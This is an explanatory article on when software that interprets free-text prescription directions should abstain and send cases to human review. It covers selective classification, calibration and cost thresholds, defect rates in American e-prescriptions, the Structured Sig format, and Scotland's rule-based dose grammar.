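# When software should decline to interpret a prescription: abstention, confidence and human review

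## Free-text prescription directions and the option of not answering

A prescription names a medicine and its strength, and usually gives directions for taking it. Pharmacists call these directions the sig, from the Latin *signetur*, "let it be labeled" (Garcia-Agundez, Kay and colleagues, 2024, *Structuring medication signeturs as a language regression task*). Most electronic prescribing systems accept free text for directions (McTaggart, Nangle and colleagues, 2018, *Use of text-mining methods to improve efficiency*). Prescribers therefore write the same instruction in many different ways, and software has to convert the text into a more regular form, such as the wording of a pharmacy label, a daily dose for a study of a drug's effects, or a structured entry in a medical record.

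Most directions are easy to interpret, but some contradict themselves, leave out something essential, or use wording that the software handles badly. A system that always produces an interpretation will get many of these wrong, and its wrong answers may look no different from its right ones. The alternative is abstention, in which the system gives no interpretation when it rates its own reading as unreliable. Whether abstention helps depends on how well the system detects its likely mistakes and on what happens to the directions it leaves uninterpreted.

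### The parts of a direction

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides a direction into five components. In "take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain", the verb is "take", the dose is "one tablet", the route is "by mouth" and the frequency is "once daily". The rest, "for pain", is auxiliary information, a loose category that can include the reason for the medicine, the time of day, the length of treatment or a maximum dose.

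Not every medicine needs every component. Directions for a cream may have no dose, only an instruction to apply it to the affected area twice daily. Other directions have two values for one component, such as one tablet in the morning and two before bedtime. These multi-line directions, as Pais and colleagues call them, made up less than 2% of the directions in their data from Amazon Pharmacy, an online pharmacy in the United States, but they carry a higher risk of error.

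Readers also need to know which medicine the directions are for. "500 mg before procedure" could mean one tablet or several, depending on the tablet's strength, and it doesn't give the route. Pais and colleagues rewrite this more clearly as "take one tablet by mouth before procedure". Writing that version requires looking up the product.

Garcia-Agundez and colleagues describe other difficulties. A range such as "take 1-3 pills a day" is a good instruction on a patient's label, but a program that must return a single daily dose has to choose a number from it. Whether a direction counts as defective therefore depends partly on its use. "Take 1 pill a day. Take 2 pills a day" is worse because the two instructions conflict. Text like this appears when a prescriber adds an instruction and leaves the record system's default wording in place. The researchers checked such cases against clinical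 notes for one drug, hydroxychloroquine, and found that the second instruction was correct. "As directed" cannot be interpreted without the patient's chart.

### From prescriber to label

In the American workflow that Pais and colleagues describe, pharmacies receive prescriptions over an electronic network or, less often, by paper, fax or telephone. During data entry, a pharmacy technician rewrites the prescriber's abbreviations and jargon in the pharmacy's standard wording. During pharmacist verification, a pharmacist checks the patient's details, the medicine, the entered directions and possible interactions with the patient's other medicines. If something is wrong, the pharmacist sends the prescription back for correction, sometimes after contacting the prescriber. An error that staff catch and correct before it reaches the patient is called a near miss. Once the pharmacist approves the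 entry, staff prepare, label and deliver the medicine.

Under the U.S. Code, the label on a dispensed prescription medicine carries any directions for use that the prescription contains. California also requires standard phrases where they apply. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Order of Adoption* for its label rule lists sixteen, including "Take 1 [insert appropriate dosage form] at bedtime".

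Under *Erroneous or Uncertain Prescriptions* in the California Code of Regulations, pharmacists may not dispense a prescription that contains any significant uncertainty or ambiguity, and must contact the prescriber for the missing information. Under *Variation from Prescriptions*, they also may not deviate from a prescription's requirements without the prescriber's prior consent, except for permitted choices of drug product. A program that picks one of two contradictory doses without flagging the conflict therefore makes a choice that a California pharmacist could not lawfully make alone.

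### Two kinds of parser

A rule-based parser uses patterns written by hand. Karystianis, Sheppard and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling and extraction of variability in free-text medication prescriptions*, built one for British general practice from 13 word lists and around 300 rules. A typical rule looks for a verb from a list ("take", "inhale", "use") followed by a number, which may be a digit, a word or a range. From "2-4 tablets" the parser records a minimum of 2, a maximum of 4 and the unit "tablet". McTaggart and colleagues arranged their rules as a grammar, in which a direction consists of a quantity, a frequency and a qualifier such as "as required", each with its own rules. Their word lists include misspellings such as "dialy". A parser of this kind abstains automatically when no rule fits, but not when the wrong rule fits. Designers can also remove the abstention by filling gaps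 with defaults. Karystianis and colleagues' system, for example, assumes a dose of one where the text gives a frequency but no dose. That may be sensible for population statistics, but on a patient's label it would add an instruction that the prescriber did not write.

A neural parser learns from examples. One design, entity tagging, labels each word or phrase with a component, such as "dose" for "one tablet", and ordinary code then assembles the tagged pieces. Pais and colleagues used DistilBERT, a compact language model, for tagging and trained it to extract exactly what the prescriber wrote, including mistakes. Another design, text generation, treats the task as translation. The model learns from pairs of raw and verified directions, then turns the prescriber's text into the pharmacy's wording piece by piece. The same team built a comparison system of this type from a model called T5.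 General-purpose language models such as GPT-4, which Garcia-Agundez and colleagues asked for an average daily dose, are also generators. A generator can correct typing errors, but it can also produce a dose or route that has no basis in the input. A tagger can mislabel words but cannot add any, although the code that assembles its output can.

Neural parsers abstain only if they are given a way to. The usual starting point is the score the parser assigns to each possible output, and a low top score is treated as a sign of doubt. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains why this may not be enough by distinguishing two grounds for abstaining. Ambiguity rejection covers inputs for which the model cannot recover the right answer, either because the input does not determine it or because the model is of the wrong kind. Novelty rejection covers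 inputs unlike anything in the training data. Scores are a poor guide to novelty because models that learn only to map inputs to outputs generally hold no information about how common an input is. In the pharmacy, a direction with two contradictory doses is ambiguous, and more training data will not resolve it. Novelty rejection would apply to an abbreviation from a clinic that has just joined the pharmacy's network, and catching it may require a separate filter that compares each new direction with the training set.

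### Four responses to doubt

Once a system has detected doubt, it can respond in several ways, which place the remaining work on different people.

The simplest way for software to abstain is to output nothing. The suggestion field stays empty and the technician types the directions from the original. The software saves no labour but also introduces no error. A research database may have no technician to fill in the field, in which case the record drops out of the analysis or the researcher has to make an assumption about it.

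When software gives an output with a warning, the user sees a provisional reading and an uncertainty signal, which is any mark, score or display that indicates how reliable the output is. If the reading is right, this is quicker than typing from scratch. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Warnings can also apply to human work. The system that Pais and colleagues describe compares the technician's entry with the prescriber's text and raises an alert if, for instance, the technician types "two tablets" where the prescriber wrote one.

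The software can escalate a direction to a technician, with or without its provisional reading. This works when the doubt comes from the software's own limits, since a technician can read an odd abbreviation or a garbled word. But if the direction gives two contradictory doses, the technician has no more information than the software about which one the prescriber meant. The California Code of Regulations also lists interpreting a prescription among the pharmacist's functions, so a technician's answer to a real question of meaning would still need a pharmacist's judgment.

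The remaining option is to call the prescriber, which is slow and takes up two professionals' time. A call is the natural remedy when the text doesn't show what the prescriber intended, and California requires one in that case.

A single confidence score does not show which of these responses is appropriate, because a score of 60% could reflect either strange wording or a missing dose. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that if a system has several overlapping tests and rejects whatever fails any one of them, the reason for the rejection is lost. A pharmacy needs that reason to route doubtful directions to the right person.

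### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Coverage and selective risk describe the performance of a system that can abstain. Coverage is the share of inputs the system interprets, and selective risk is the share of those interpretations that are wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines both for a classifier paired with a selection function g, which equals 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of g, and selective risk is the average of error × g, divided by coverage.

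Suppose a parser processes 1,000 directions and would misread 55 of them. If it interprets them all, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 5.5%. If it interprets only the 800 with the highest confidence scores, and misreads 10 of those, coverage falls to 80% and selective risk to 1.25%. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible confidence cut-off gives a risk-coverage curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on that curve. A designer can set the highest acceptable risk and maximize coverage, or set the lowest acceptable coverage and minimize risk.

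Geifman and El-Yaniv tested abstention on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network misclassified about 6.5% of the images when it had to answer every time. When it could abstain on roughly 21% of them, its error rate on the rest fell to 0.9%. Their method keeps the error rate within a chosen limit with high probability, provided that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample used to set the cut-off for abstaining. Pharmacies cannot rely on that condition, because a new prescriber or a change in a record system's default text alters the mix of directions.

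For a risk-coverage curve, confidence scores need only put the inputs in the right order. Calibration is a stricter requirement: stated confidence should agree with actual accuracy, so that outputs given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The common summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the outputs into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

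ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total. The same 1,000 directions might divide as follows:

| Directions in group | Average stated confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 99.75% | 790 | 98.75% | 1 point |
| 150 | 90% | 120 | 80% | 10 points |
| 50 | 60% | 35 | 70% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

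A parser that attached 94.5% confidence to each of these directions would have an ECE of zero, yet its scores would be useless for deciding when to abstain. ECE can also understate the gaps that matter most. In the largest group the gap is only one point, but the true error rate is 1.25%, five times the 0.25% implied by the scores.

### What an error costs and what a review costs

Where to set the cut-off depends on the price of a mistake relative to the price of a check. Let q be the chance that the output is wrong, C_e the cost of an error, C_r the cost of a review and h the reviewer's own error rate. Assume for now that nobody checks the result later. Giving the output has an expected cost of q × C_e. Sending the direction for review costs C_r for certain, plus h × C_e for the mistakes the reviewer makes. Review is cheaper when q × C_e > C_r + h × C_e, and dividing by C_e gives the rule:

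abstain when q > C_r/C_e + h

With h = 0 this is the reject option that Chow analyzed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it in terms of confidence. If an error has cost 1 and a rejection has cost c, the model should reject whenever the probability of its best answer is 1 − c or lower. The term for the reviewer's errors follows from later work on deferring to experts. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag include the expert's mistakes in the cost of deferring and allow for an additional cost of deferring. Without that additional cost, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses the same condition and adds that the expert may have knowledge the model lacks, as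 a pharmacist with access to the patient's chart does.

If C_r = 1 and C_e = 200, one error costs as much as 200 reviews. With a perfect reviewer, the software should answer only when its chance of error is below 1/200, or 0.5%. If the reviewer errs 1% of the time, that threshold rises to 1.5%. Answering all 800 high-confidence directions in the table produces 10 errors, at a cost of 2,000. Having a perfect reviewer check them instead would cost 800. With a reviewer who errs 1% of the time, the cost would be 800 for the reviews plus 1,600 for eight errors, which is more than the 2,000 for answering them all. The case for abstention therefore depends a good deal on reviewers' real error rates.

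The technician's error rate, h, also varies from one direction to the next. A technician may almost never misread an unusual abbreviation, but will be wrong about half the time when guessing between two contradictory doses. If a call to the prescriber costs 10 and always settles the matter, calling is better than relying on the technician when h exceeds 4.5%, because 1 + 200h is then greater than 10.

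Pharmacists check prescriptions later, at verification. If they caught nine errors in ten, whether from the software or the reviewer, the expected cost of an error would fall from 200 to 20 (ignoring the cost of rework), and the threshold with a perfect reviewer would rise to 5%. These figures hold only if pharmacists check as carefully when a plausible suggestion is already on the screen.

Costs are also hard to estimate, which is partly why Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred to work with a target risk. A single value of C_e is unrealistic for a pharmacy, because misreading a direction for a skin cream may do little harm, while entering a weekly dose of methotrexate as a daily one can kill. Separate thresholds for different medicines would fit the rule better than a single threshold.

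The most serious difficulty is that q is only an estimate. Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are exact, but Hendrickx and colleagues consider it inappropriate when they are estimated from data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also found that errors in the probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. The probabilities can be somewhat less accurate than full calibration would require. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system with a threshold of 0.8 makes the same decision whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so its estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 99.5%, though, even that is hard to establish. A parser would have to get about 600 comparable directions right in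 a row before its owners could be 95% confident that its error rate on them was below 0.5%.

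## What reaches American pharmacies

How often a parser should abstain depends first on what prescribers send. Two research teams have counted defective directions in American electronic prescriptions. One found defects in about 10% of directions and the other in about 51%, mostly because the teams counted different things.

Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (*Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions*, 2018) drew a random sample of 25,000 from the 831,590 new prescriptions that one national pharmacy chain received electronically on July 21, 2014. The sampled prescriptions came from 22,152 prescribers and 501 prescribing programs. The researchers were from Midwestern University and Surescripts, the company whose network carries electronic prescriptions between American prescribers and pharmacies.

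Two pharmacists sorted the directions by meaning into 3,797 distinct instructions. The most common, one tablet by mouth once daily, made up a fifth of the sample and appeared in 832 different wordings. The top 25 instructions covered 51% of prescriptions, so a parser can handle half of the traffic by learning a short list of meanings and their many wordings. Novelty rejection matters most for the 3,223 instructions that appeared three times or fewer, which together made up about 16% of the sample.

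After two months of training, two pharmacy technicians then looked for defects, which the team defined as gaps or ambiguities that would probably force the pharmacy to ask the prescriber. They found that 2,516 directions, or 10.1%, had at least one defect.

| Defect | Example | Number | Share of all 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dose | Atenolol 50 mg tablet: "BID" (twice daily) | 1,622 | 6.5% |
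| No site on the body | Acanya gel: "TOP QAM" (on the skin every morning) | 514 | 2.1% |
| Text meant for another field | Fosamax 70 mg tablet: "Please enter as generic Alendronate" | 479 | 1.9% |
| Conflict with the medicine | Metronidazole 250 mg tablet: "5 mL, oral, three times daily" | 168 | 0.7% |
| Contradictory, ambiguous or nonsensical | Aldactone 25 mg tablet: "daily, M W Friday (not daily)" | 94 | 0.4% |
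| Hard to read because of repetition | Clomid 50 mg tablet: the same regimen twice, in different words | 67 | 0.3% |
| No frequency | Quinapril 10 mg tablet: "Take 1 tab 1 orally" | 61 | 0.2% |
| Not in English, or uninterpretable | Metformin 1000 mg tablet: "tome una tableta 2 veces al dia" | 17 | 0.07% |
| Cut off | Metformin 500 mg tablet: "Take 2 tablets in the am and take 2 tablets in" | 3 | 0.01% |

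The 10.1% figure could be too low or too high. Yang and colleagues call it conservative because technicians may miss problems that take a pharmacist's training to spot. But their reviewers were strict about creams and ointments. Of 253 directions to apply a product to the affected area twice daily, they marked 235 as defective, usually because the prescriber had not specified an amount such as "a thin film". Pais and colleagues treat a cream without a dose as normal. A parser that abstained whenever the amount of cream was missing would probably send staff many directions that they would have labeled as written.

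### What pharmacy staff change

*Work effort, readability and quality of pharmacy transcription of patient directions* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compared the directions prescribers wrote with those an American mail-order pharmacy printed, using 529,990 pairs from January 2017 to October 2018. Pharmacy staff had changed at least one character in 83.8% of the directions, with a median of 18 characters inserted or deleted.

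Most of that editing translated directions into plain language. For example, "1 p.o. q. day" became "take 1 tablet by mouth every day", and the median reading level fell from the 11th or 12th grade to the 4th. The edit rate is therefore a poor measure of how many directions were hard to interpret.

Two researchers checked a random sample of 966 pairs for quality. Each direction had to include its essential parts, give a reason for any "as needed", and name the source of the instructions for any "as directed". Abbreviations and medical jargon counted as defects. By this standard, 51.4% of the prescribers' directions had at least one problem. The standard suits a patient's label, but it is too strict for deciding when software should abstain, since any competent parser can interpret "po" as "by mouth".

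After editing, 11.3% of the directions had a problem. Staff had fully repaired 395 of the 497 defective directions and introduced problems into seven that had none. Staff can usually infer a missing verb or route from the product, since people take tablets by mouth, but they often cannot infer a missing dose. They also rarely supplied the reason for taking an "as needed" medicine. That reason was missing from 3.5% of directions before editing and 3.6% after.

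By a rough estimate from the study's figures, the cost of abstaining depends heavily on who receives the direction. Zheng and colleagues estimate that typing a direction takes a median of 6.64 seconds, not counting time spent thinking or seeking clarification. They cite earlier research in which a pharmacist needed an average of 6.07 minutes to correct a prescription with a quality problem. At the median wages they quote, $15.72 an hour for a technician and $60.64 for a pharmacist, the typing costs about three cents and the correction about six dollars.

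Pharmacies also seem to contact prescribers less often than the 10.1% defect rate would suggest. In another study that Zheng and colleagues cite, only 2.0% of new electronic prescriptions led to a request for clarification. The settings differ, but if both figures are roughly right, staff resolve most defective directions themselves or print them on the label unchanged. Neither research team compared the labels with what the prescriber had meant, so we don't know how often staff guessed correctly.

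### Who can settle a doubtful direction

Some directions are ambiguous to any reader, and only the prescriber can settle them. The atenolol prescription in the table gives a frequency but no dose. It probably means one tablet twice daily, but it could also mean half a tablet or two tablets. The Aldactone direction also gives no dose, and it contradicts itself.

A parser's confidence scores may not reveal such problems. Surescripts' *Medication Elements*, a page of current network rules, gives "take 1 capsule by mouth twice a day once daily" as an example of unacceptable text. An entity tagger could correctly label both "twice a day" and "once daily" as frequencies, with high confidence. Detecting the conflict would require a further check that compares the two and finds no word such as "then" connecting them.

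Other directions are clear on their own but contradict another field of the prescription. For example, "5 mL, oral, three times daily" is a complete instruction for a liquid, but the prescriber ordered metronidazole tablets. Software can detect this error only by comparing the unit and route in the directions with the product.

The field for notes to the pharmacist causes similar trouble. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) describes a prescription for Depakote, an anticonvulsant, with directions to take five tablets "as directed". The note specified one in the morning, one in the evening and three at bedtime. The pharmacy's computer did not copy the note, a technician left part of it out when typing it in, and the verifying pharmacist missed the omission. A pharmacist found the mistake at the first refill, but the patient had been on the regimen for some time and was taking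 the tablets correctly.

A pharmacist may be able to settle a conflict of this kind without asking the prescriber. The Depakote fields agree on the total, so a pharmacist who reads both can see that the note supplies the schedule. In another of ISMP's cases, the directions for gabapentin called for one tablet three times a day, while the note called for two a day in the first week. The note seems to be what the prescriber intended, but nothing else on the prescription confirms it, and the patient's starting dose depends on which is right. ISMP recommends asking the prescriber whenever a prescription carries two sets of directions. That is the safer policy for software too, because a program cannot easily tell harmless extra detail from a change of dose.

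The 168 conflicts in the table are only those with the medicine, so conflicts between fields may be more common overall. In a separate set of 2,914 electronic prescriptions with free-text fields, reviewers found internal discrepancies in 16.1% and judged that most of these could harm a patient.

A technician can handle directions that are clear to pharmacy staff but too hard for the parser, subject to the pharmacist's usual check. The directions on the Clomid prescription are two tablets daily for five days, then 100 mg daily on days 5 to 9 of the cycle. With 50 mg tablets these are the same instruction, but a parser might add them together. One eye-drop prescription begins "1 gtt Q15 min OD for the first hour then Q1hr". Here "OD" means the right eye, although elsewhere it can mean once daily. A technician who reads Spanish can enter the metformin direction in seconds.

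Tapers, in which the dose falls step by step, are another example. *SigText*, Surescripts' guidance on writing directions, offers a model wording for prednisone: six tablets daily for two days, five for two days, four for two days, then "continue to decrease by 1 tab every 2 days until gone". A pharmacist will read this as 42 tablets over 12 days, but a tagger will find the numbers six, five, four and one. The "1" is the size of the reduction, and the later doses of three and two tablets are not written out.

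People misread tapers as well. Yang and colleagues quote a prescription that begins "1 po tid x3 days", which means one tablet three times a day for three days, but they present it as an example of an instruction to take the tablets for two days. Experts studying this kind of text missed the error, whether it arose in the classification or in the writing of the article.

A stronger parser will need less help with tapers and eye drops, but it will still have to abstain when the dose is missing.

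### The structured format and its limits

The National Council for Prescription Drug Programs, which maintains the American standard for electronic prescriptions, developed the Structured and Codified Sig format in 2008 to try to make interpretation unnecessary. The prescriber's software sends the dose, unit, route, frequency and other parts in separate fields, with codes from standard medical vocabularies, so that all 832 ways of writing "one tablet by mouth once daily" arrive as the same entry. The pharmacy's software can then build its own label wording from the codes. One pharmacy reported that structured directions cut the time needed to fill a prescription by ten seconds, or a third, according to Surescripts' *2019 Prescription Accuracy Impact Report* (2019).

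The codes accompany the free text rather than replace it. For years, few prescribers' systems sent them. HealthTechZone (2016) observed that most users preferred to type whatever they wanted, and Zheng and colleagues point to missing terms in the code sets and ambiguity when a direction combines several parts. Surescripts put use at 1% of new prescriptions in 2016 and 4% in 2018. For 2021 it reported a rise from 11% to 23%, though it worded this as a share of electronic health record systems.

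Researchers found structured directions in 32.4% of a random sample of 3.8 million prescriptions from 2019 to 2021, well above the network's own figures. Differences in the sample, or in what counts as valid use, might explain the gap. The researchers used language-processing software to pick out the verb, dose, frequency, route, duration and reason for the medicine in the free text, and compared the results with the coded fields. Every component except the reason for the medicine appeared more often in structured directions than in free text.

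But 10.3% of the structured directions had quality problems. This figure is not comparable with the 10.1% that Yang and colleagues found in free text, because codes can also disagree with the words beside them. For example, a prescriber might pick "once daily" from a menu, which records the matching code, and then add "increase to twice daily after one week" by hand. Unless the software updates the codes, the pharmacy receives two different regimens. A system that reads only the codes will process the wrong one without flagging it, while a system that reads both can detect the conflict and abstain.

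The most recent figures measure translation by software more than adoption by prescribers. Sig IQ, Surescripts' machine-learning product, converts free-text directions into the structured format as messages pass through the network. Surescripts extended it to new prescriptions in November 2024, after using it for medication histories, the records of past prescriptions that clinicians consult (Surescripts, 2024). Healthcare Innovation's *Surescripts Report Highlights Data Quality, Automation Improvements in E-Prescribing* (2026) reports that in 2025 Sig IQ augmented 12.7% of all e-prescribing transactions and 60% of medication-history responses, up from 52% a year earlier.

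Sig IQ is a parser, so coded fields may no longer record the prescriber's choice. Surescripts says that pharmacists review every direction the product handles. Medication histories delivered in 2024 contained 4.1 billion structured directions, so pharmacists presumably approve each distinct wording once and the software reuses the result. This would suit common wordings, but it could not catch a conflict with the medicine or the notes on a particular prescription unless the software also checked those fields.

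Current network rules address several of these failures. Surescripts requires the codes to match the text in meaning, and tells senders to use free text alone when the structured format cannot hold the full directions. This is a form of abstention by the prescriber, and it means the hardest directions will keep arriving as free text. Surescripts' *Note* bars directions from the notes field and advises prescribers to use paper, fax or telephone if the directions fit nowhere else. For directions that exceed the character limit, Surescripts suggests "take as directed per physician written instructions", which is accurate but contains no dose for a parser to extract. A federal rule in the Federal Register (2024) makes a newer version of the prescription standard the only permitted one from January 1, 2028, but the network's current rules for that standard still require free text and make the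 structured fields conditional.

Some vendors now flag unclear directions before the prescription leaves the clinic. MEDENT's *SIG Alerts* (2026) announces a caution icon beside any direction that lacks a dose, unit, route or frequency. If the prescriber tries to send it anyway, a full-screen notice urges a correction. The prescriber is the one person who knows the missing dose, and can add it in a few seconds instead of answering a telephone call later. As described, however, the check is for missing parts, so it would not flag a direction with two complete but contradictory doses.

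## Scotland's grammar for dose instructions

British doctors also write directions as free text. British health systems still have no nationally adopted standard format for them, according to Community Pharmacy England's *Computable dose instructions standards* (2018, last updated August 2026). The Prescribing Information System, Scotland's national database of prescriptions issued outside hospital, stores this text and grows by about 100 million records a year. To study how much of a drug people took, researchers have to convert the text into numbers.

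McTaggart and colleagues built an early large rule-based parser for dose instructions, and since April 2017 researchers have been able to request its output along with their data. Pharmacies do not use it, so a misreading distorts a study but never reaches a medicine label. But this also means that no technician handles the directions the parser cannot read.

### How the grammar reads a direction

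The team wrote the grammar in Prolog, a programming language in which grammar rules can run directly as code. The grammar has 23 high-level rules, which set out the possible orders for the parts of a direction. Another 217 rules identify the parts. Of these, 34 deal with quantity, 70 with frequency and 24 with the qualifiers "as required" and "as directed". The remaining 89 recognize text that the program can ignore, such as "dispense weekly". The word lists hold 1,242 entries, 400 of them specific word combinations that the general rules could not process.

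Take the direction "one or two to be taken every 4 to 6 hours":

1. A high-level rule matches the whole text as a quantity followed by a frequency. "To be taken" belongs to neither, so the program ignores it.
2. A quantity rule matches "one" as a minimum, "or" as the sign of a range and "two" as a maximum.
3. An interval rule matches "every" as the sign of a gap between doses, then "4" as its minimum, "to" as the sign of a range, "6" as its maximum and "hours" as its unit.
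4. The unit of quantity stays blank. Prescribers often omit "tablet", and the program records a unit only where it adds meaning, as "ml" does.

The result is an amount of 1 to 2 and an interval of 4 to 6 hours. The doses-per-day fields and both qualifiers stay empty.

The program abstains automatically when no combination of rules fits the text, as rule-based parsers do. Whether the rules fit depends on the form of the text, which is only loosely related to whether the reading would be right. The rules for ignorable text weaken that relation further. They let the program skip a phrase of any length that matches no quantity or frequency rule, so that a harmless remark does not block the parse. But the program might also read "one daily exept sundays" as one a day, because it would not recognize the misspelled exception and would skip it.

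### Recording a choice of dose

McTaggart and colleagues call their policy "zero-assumption", meaning that the program should add no assumptions. If a direction includes "as required", the program sets a flag and leaves the stated dose and frequency unchanged. It also keeps "every 4 hours" separate from "six times a day". Reviewers had objected to treating the two as equal because that would probably overestimate consumption, since patients presumably sleep through some of the doses. The policy has exceptions, such as converting "two with each meal" to a dose of two, three times a day, which assumes three meals.

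Earlier British parsers made more of these decisions for the user. *An algorithm to derive a numerical daily dose* (Shah and Martinez, 2006) describes a program that reduces each direction to a single figure. For "two tablets up to three times daily", it would return three tablets a day, halfway between none and six. One flag marks the figure as an average and another shows that the medicine is taken as needed, so a user can see that the patient had a choice but not the range of doses allowed.

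Karystianis and colleagues kept the limits of the range but set the minimum frequency to zero for "as required". "Half a tablet twice a day when required" becomes half a tablet, zero to two times a day, so the user can no longer distinguish it from "up to twice a day". Their system also converts intervals into daily frequencies, so the direction parsed above becomes one or two tablets, four to six times a day. It averages unequal doses, so "one every morning and two every night" becomes 1.5 twice a day, which keeps the daily total but not the schedule.

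The Scottish output can also mislead, because the dose and frequency fields for "half a tablet twice a day when required" are identical to those for a fixed regimen, and only the flag differs. A researcher who overlooks the flag will count every optional dose as taken. That would be a serious mistake for inhalers and similar medicines. In *Application of natural language processing methods to extract coded data*, Nangle, McTaggart and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of the program on prescriptions from 2014 and found that 27.9% of directions for respiratory drugs contained a term meaning "as required".

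Jani, Yimer and colleagues (2023), in *Take up to eight tablets per day*, measured how much these choices can affect a study. Their software package doseminer follows Karystianis and colleagues' method but reports ranges and lets the researcher choose a value within them. A companion package, drugprepr, then works out how long each prescription lasted:

duration in days = (quantity supplied × dose interval in days) / (doses per interval × units per dose)

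Suppose a patient receives 240 tablets with the direction "take one to two tablets up to four times a day". At the maximum of eight tablets a day, the tablets last 30 days. At one tablet per dose and the average frequency of two doses a day, they last 120 days. At the minimum frequency of zero, the duration formula divides by zero, and drugprepr has to replace the result later.

Jani and colleagues applied nine combinations of minimum, average and maximum values to 190,754 opioid prescriptions from British general practice, of which 41.6% gave the patient some choice. Across the combinations, estimated time on opioids ranged from 5,619 to 9,832 person-years, and the hazard ratio for fractures (the rate on opioids relative to the rate off them) ranged from 2.71 to 3.24. The confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers consider the ratios largely similar, but they warn that results might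 differ for other drugs and side effects. They cannot tell which combination is right, because only the patients know what they took.

### What the reviewers checked

McTaggart and colleagues aimed for structured output for at least 85% of distinct directions, with an error rate below 1%. They began with the 1,000 most common directions, corrected the rules, and moved on to the next 1,000. For the formal validation, at least two reviewers from a group of pharmacists, doctors and researchers examined each file of results.

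The test set had 15,593 distinct directions: all 13,593 that occurred at least 1,000 times in the database, plus 2,000 rarer ones. The program gave an output for 13,152 of them (84.34%), and 767 of those outputs were wrong. This coverage narrowly missed its target, and the selective risk, 5.83%, was nearly six times the intended limit.

The reviewers also looked at the 2,441 directions with no output and could interpret 48% of them. The grammar had failed on these, and the team used the reviewers' interpretations to improve it. The reviewers gave no interpretation for the rest, which suggests that many contained no usable dose and that returning nothing was correct.

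After these revisions, the team ran the final grammar on 458,227,687 prescriptions and obtained output for 92.3%. They did not report a new error rate, so the 94.2% accuracy figure describes an earlier version of the program than the 92.3% coverage figure. The accuracy figure also gives each distinct wording equal weight, while the coverage figure counts prescriptions. The team added automated tests to catch changes that broke earlier correct results, and planned a review after 12 months of use.

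The final error rate across prescriptions is probably well below 5.83%, because reviewers had checked all 13,593 common wordings, which account for 89% of prescriptions with directions. SCIMP's *NHS Dose Syntax Recommendations April 2015* (2015) describes how general practitioners' software expands shorthand such as "1 tid" into a full sentence, which partly explains why so few wordings cover so many prescriptions. The remaining 51 million or so prescriptions use nearly five million rarer wordings, of which the reviewers saw 2,000. Even if the program had met its target error rate of 1% overall, it would have misread about four million prescriptions.

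The early version of the grammar that Nangle and colleagues tested gave output for 95.1% of prescriptions for gastrointestinal drugs, 98.5% for cardiovascular drugs and 97.4% for respiratory drugs. The final version gave output for 91.6%, 96.8% and 95.3%. Coverage alone is not enough to judge whether the revisions helped, because the final version may have lost directions that it could once read, or it may have stopped misreading unclear ones. Distinguishing between these explanations would require error rates for both versions on the same prescriptions.

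The published accuracy figures also do not show which of the three British parsers is most accurate. Shah and Martinez checked 1,000 texts, and among those that stated a daily dose, their program read 758 correctly, misread four and missed five. That is a selective risk of about 0.5%, but the program only had to get one number right. Karystianis and colleagues required all seven of their fields to be correct and reached 90.9% on 220 directions. Their system almost never abstained. In a larger set of 56,114 common directions, it found nothing to extract in only 406. It also gave only one reading of ambiguous text. Their example "take 1 2 3 times per day" could mean one or two tablets three times a day, or one tablet two or three times a day. A grammar could search for a second valid parse and abstain if it found one.

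### Which directions go missing

The Scottish parser failed more often on some kinds of medicine than on others. The last two columns below are shares of the translated prescriptions only.

| Drug group | Prescriptions (millions) | Translated | Range in dose or frequency | "As required" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 141.7 | 96.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Respiratory | 35.2 | 95.3% | 6.7% | 18.5% |
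| Infections | 25.5 | 94.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Gastrointestinal | 49.6 | 91.6% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Musculoskeletal | 20.2 | 91.6% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Cytotoxics and immunosuppressants | 2.2 | 87.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Central nervous system | 110.9 | 86.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% |

Drugs for the central nervous system, which include painkillers, made up 24% of all prescriptions but 42% of those without a translation. McTaggart and colleagues attribute this to doctors adjusting the dose for each patient, often over time. Their grammar has trouble with directions that change the dose partway, such as "one daily for 5 days and then one twice daily thereafter".

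Dropping the untranslated prescriptions would therefore bias many studies. Doses tend to change when a patient starts or stops a drug, so a study of side effects in the first weeks of treatment could lose the prescriptions it most needed. The remaining data would make treatment look steadier than it was. McTaggart and colleagues expect researchers to interpret the untranslated directions by hand or write extra rules for them. This amounts to escalation to a person, but only if the researcher does the work.

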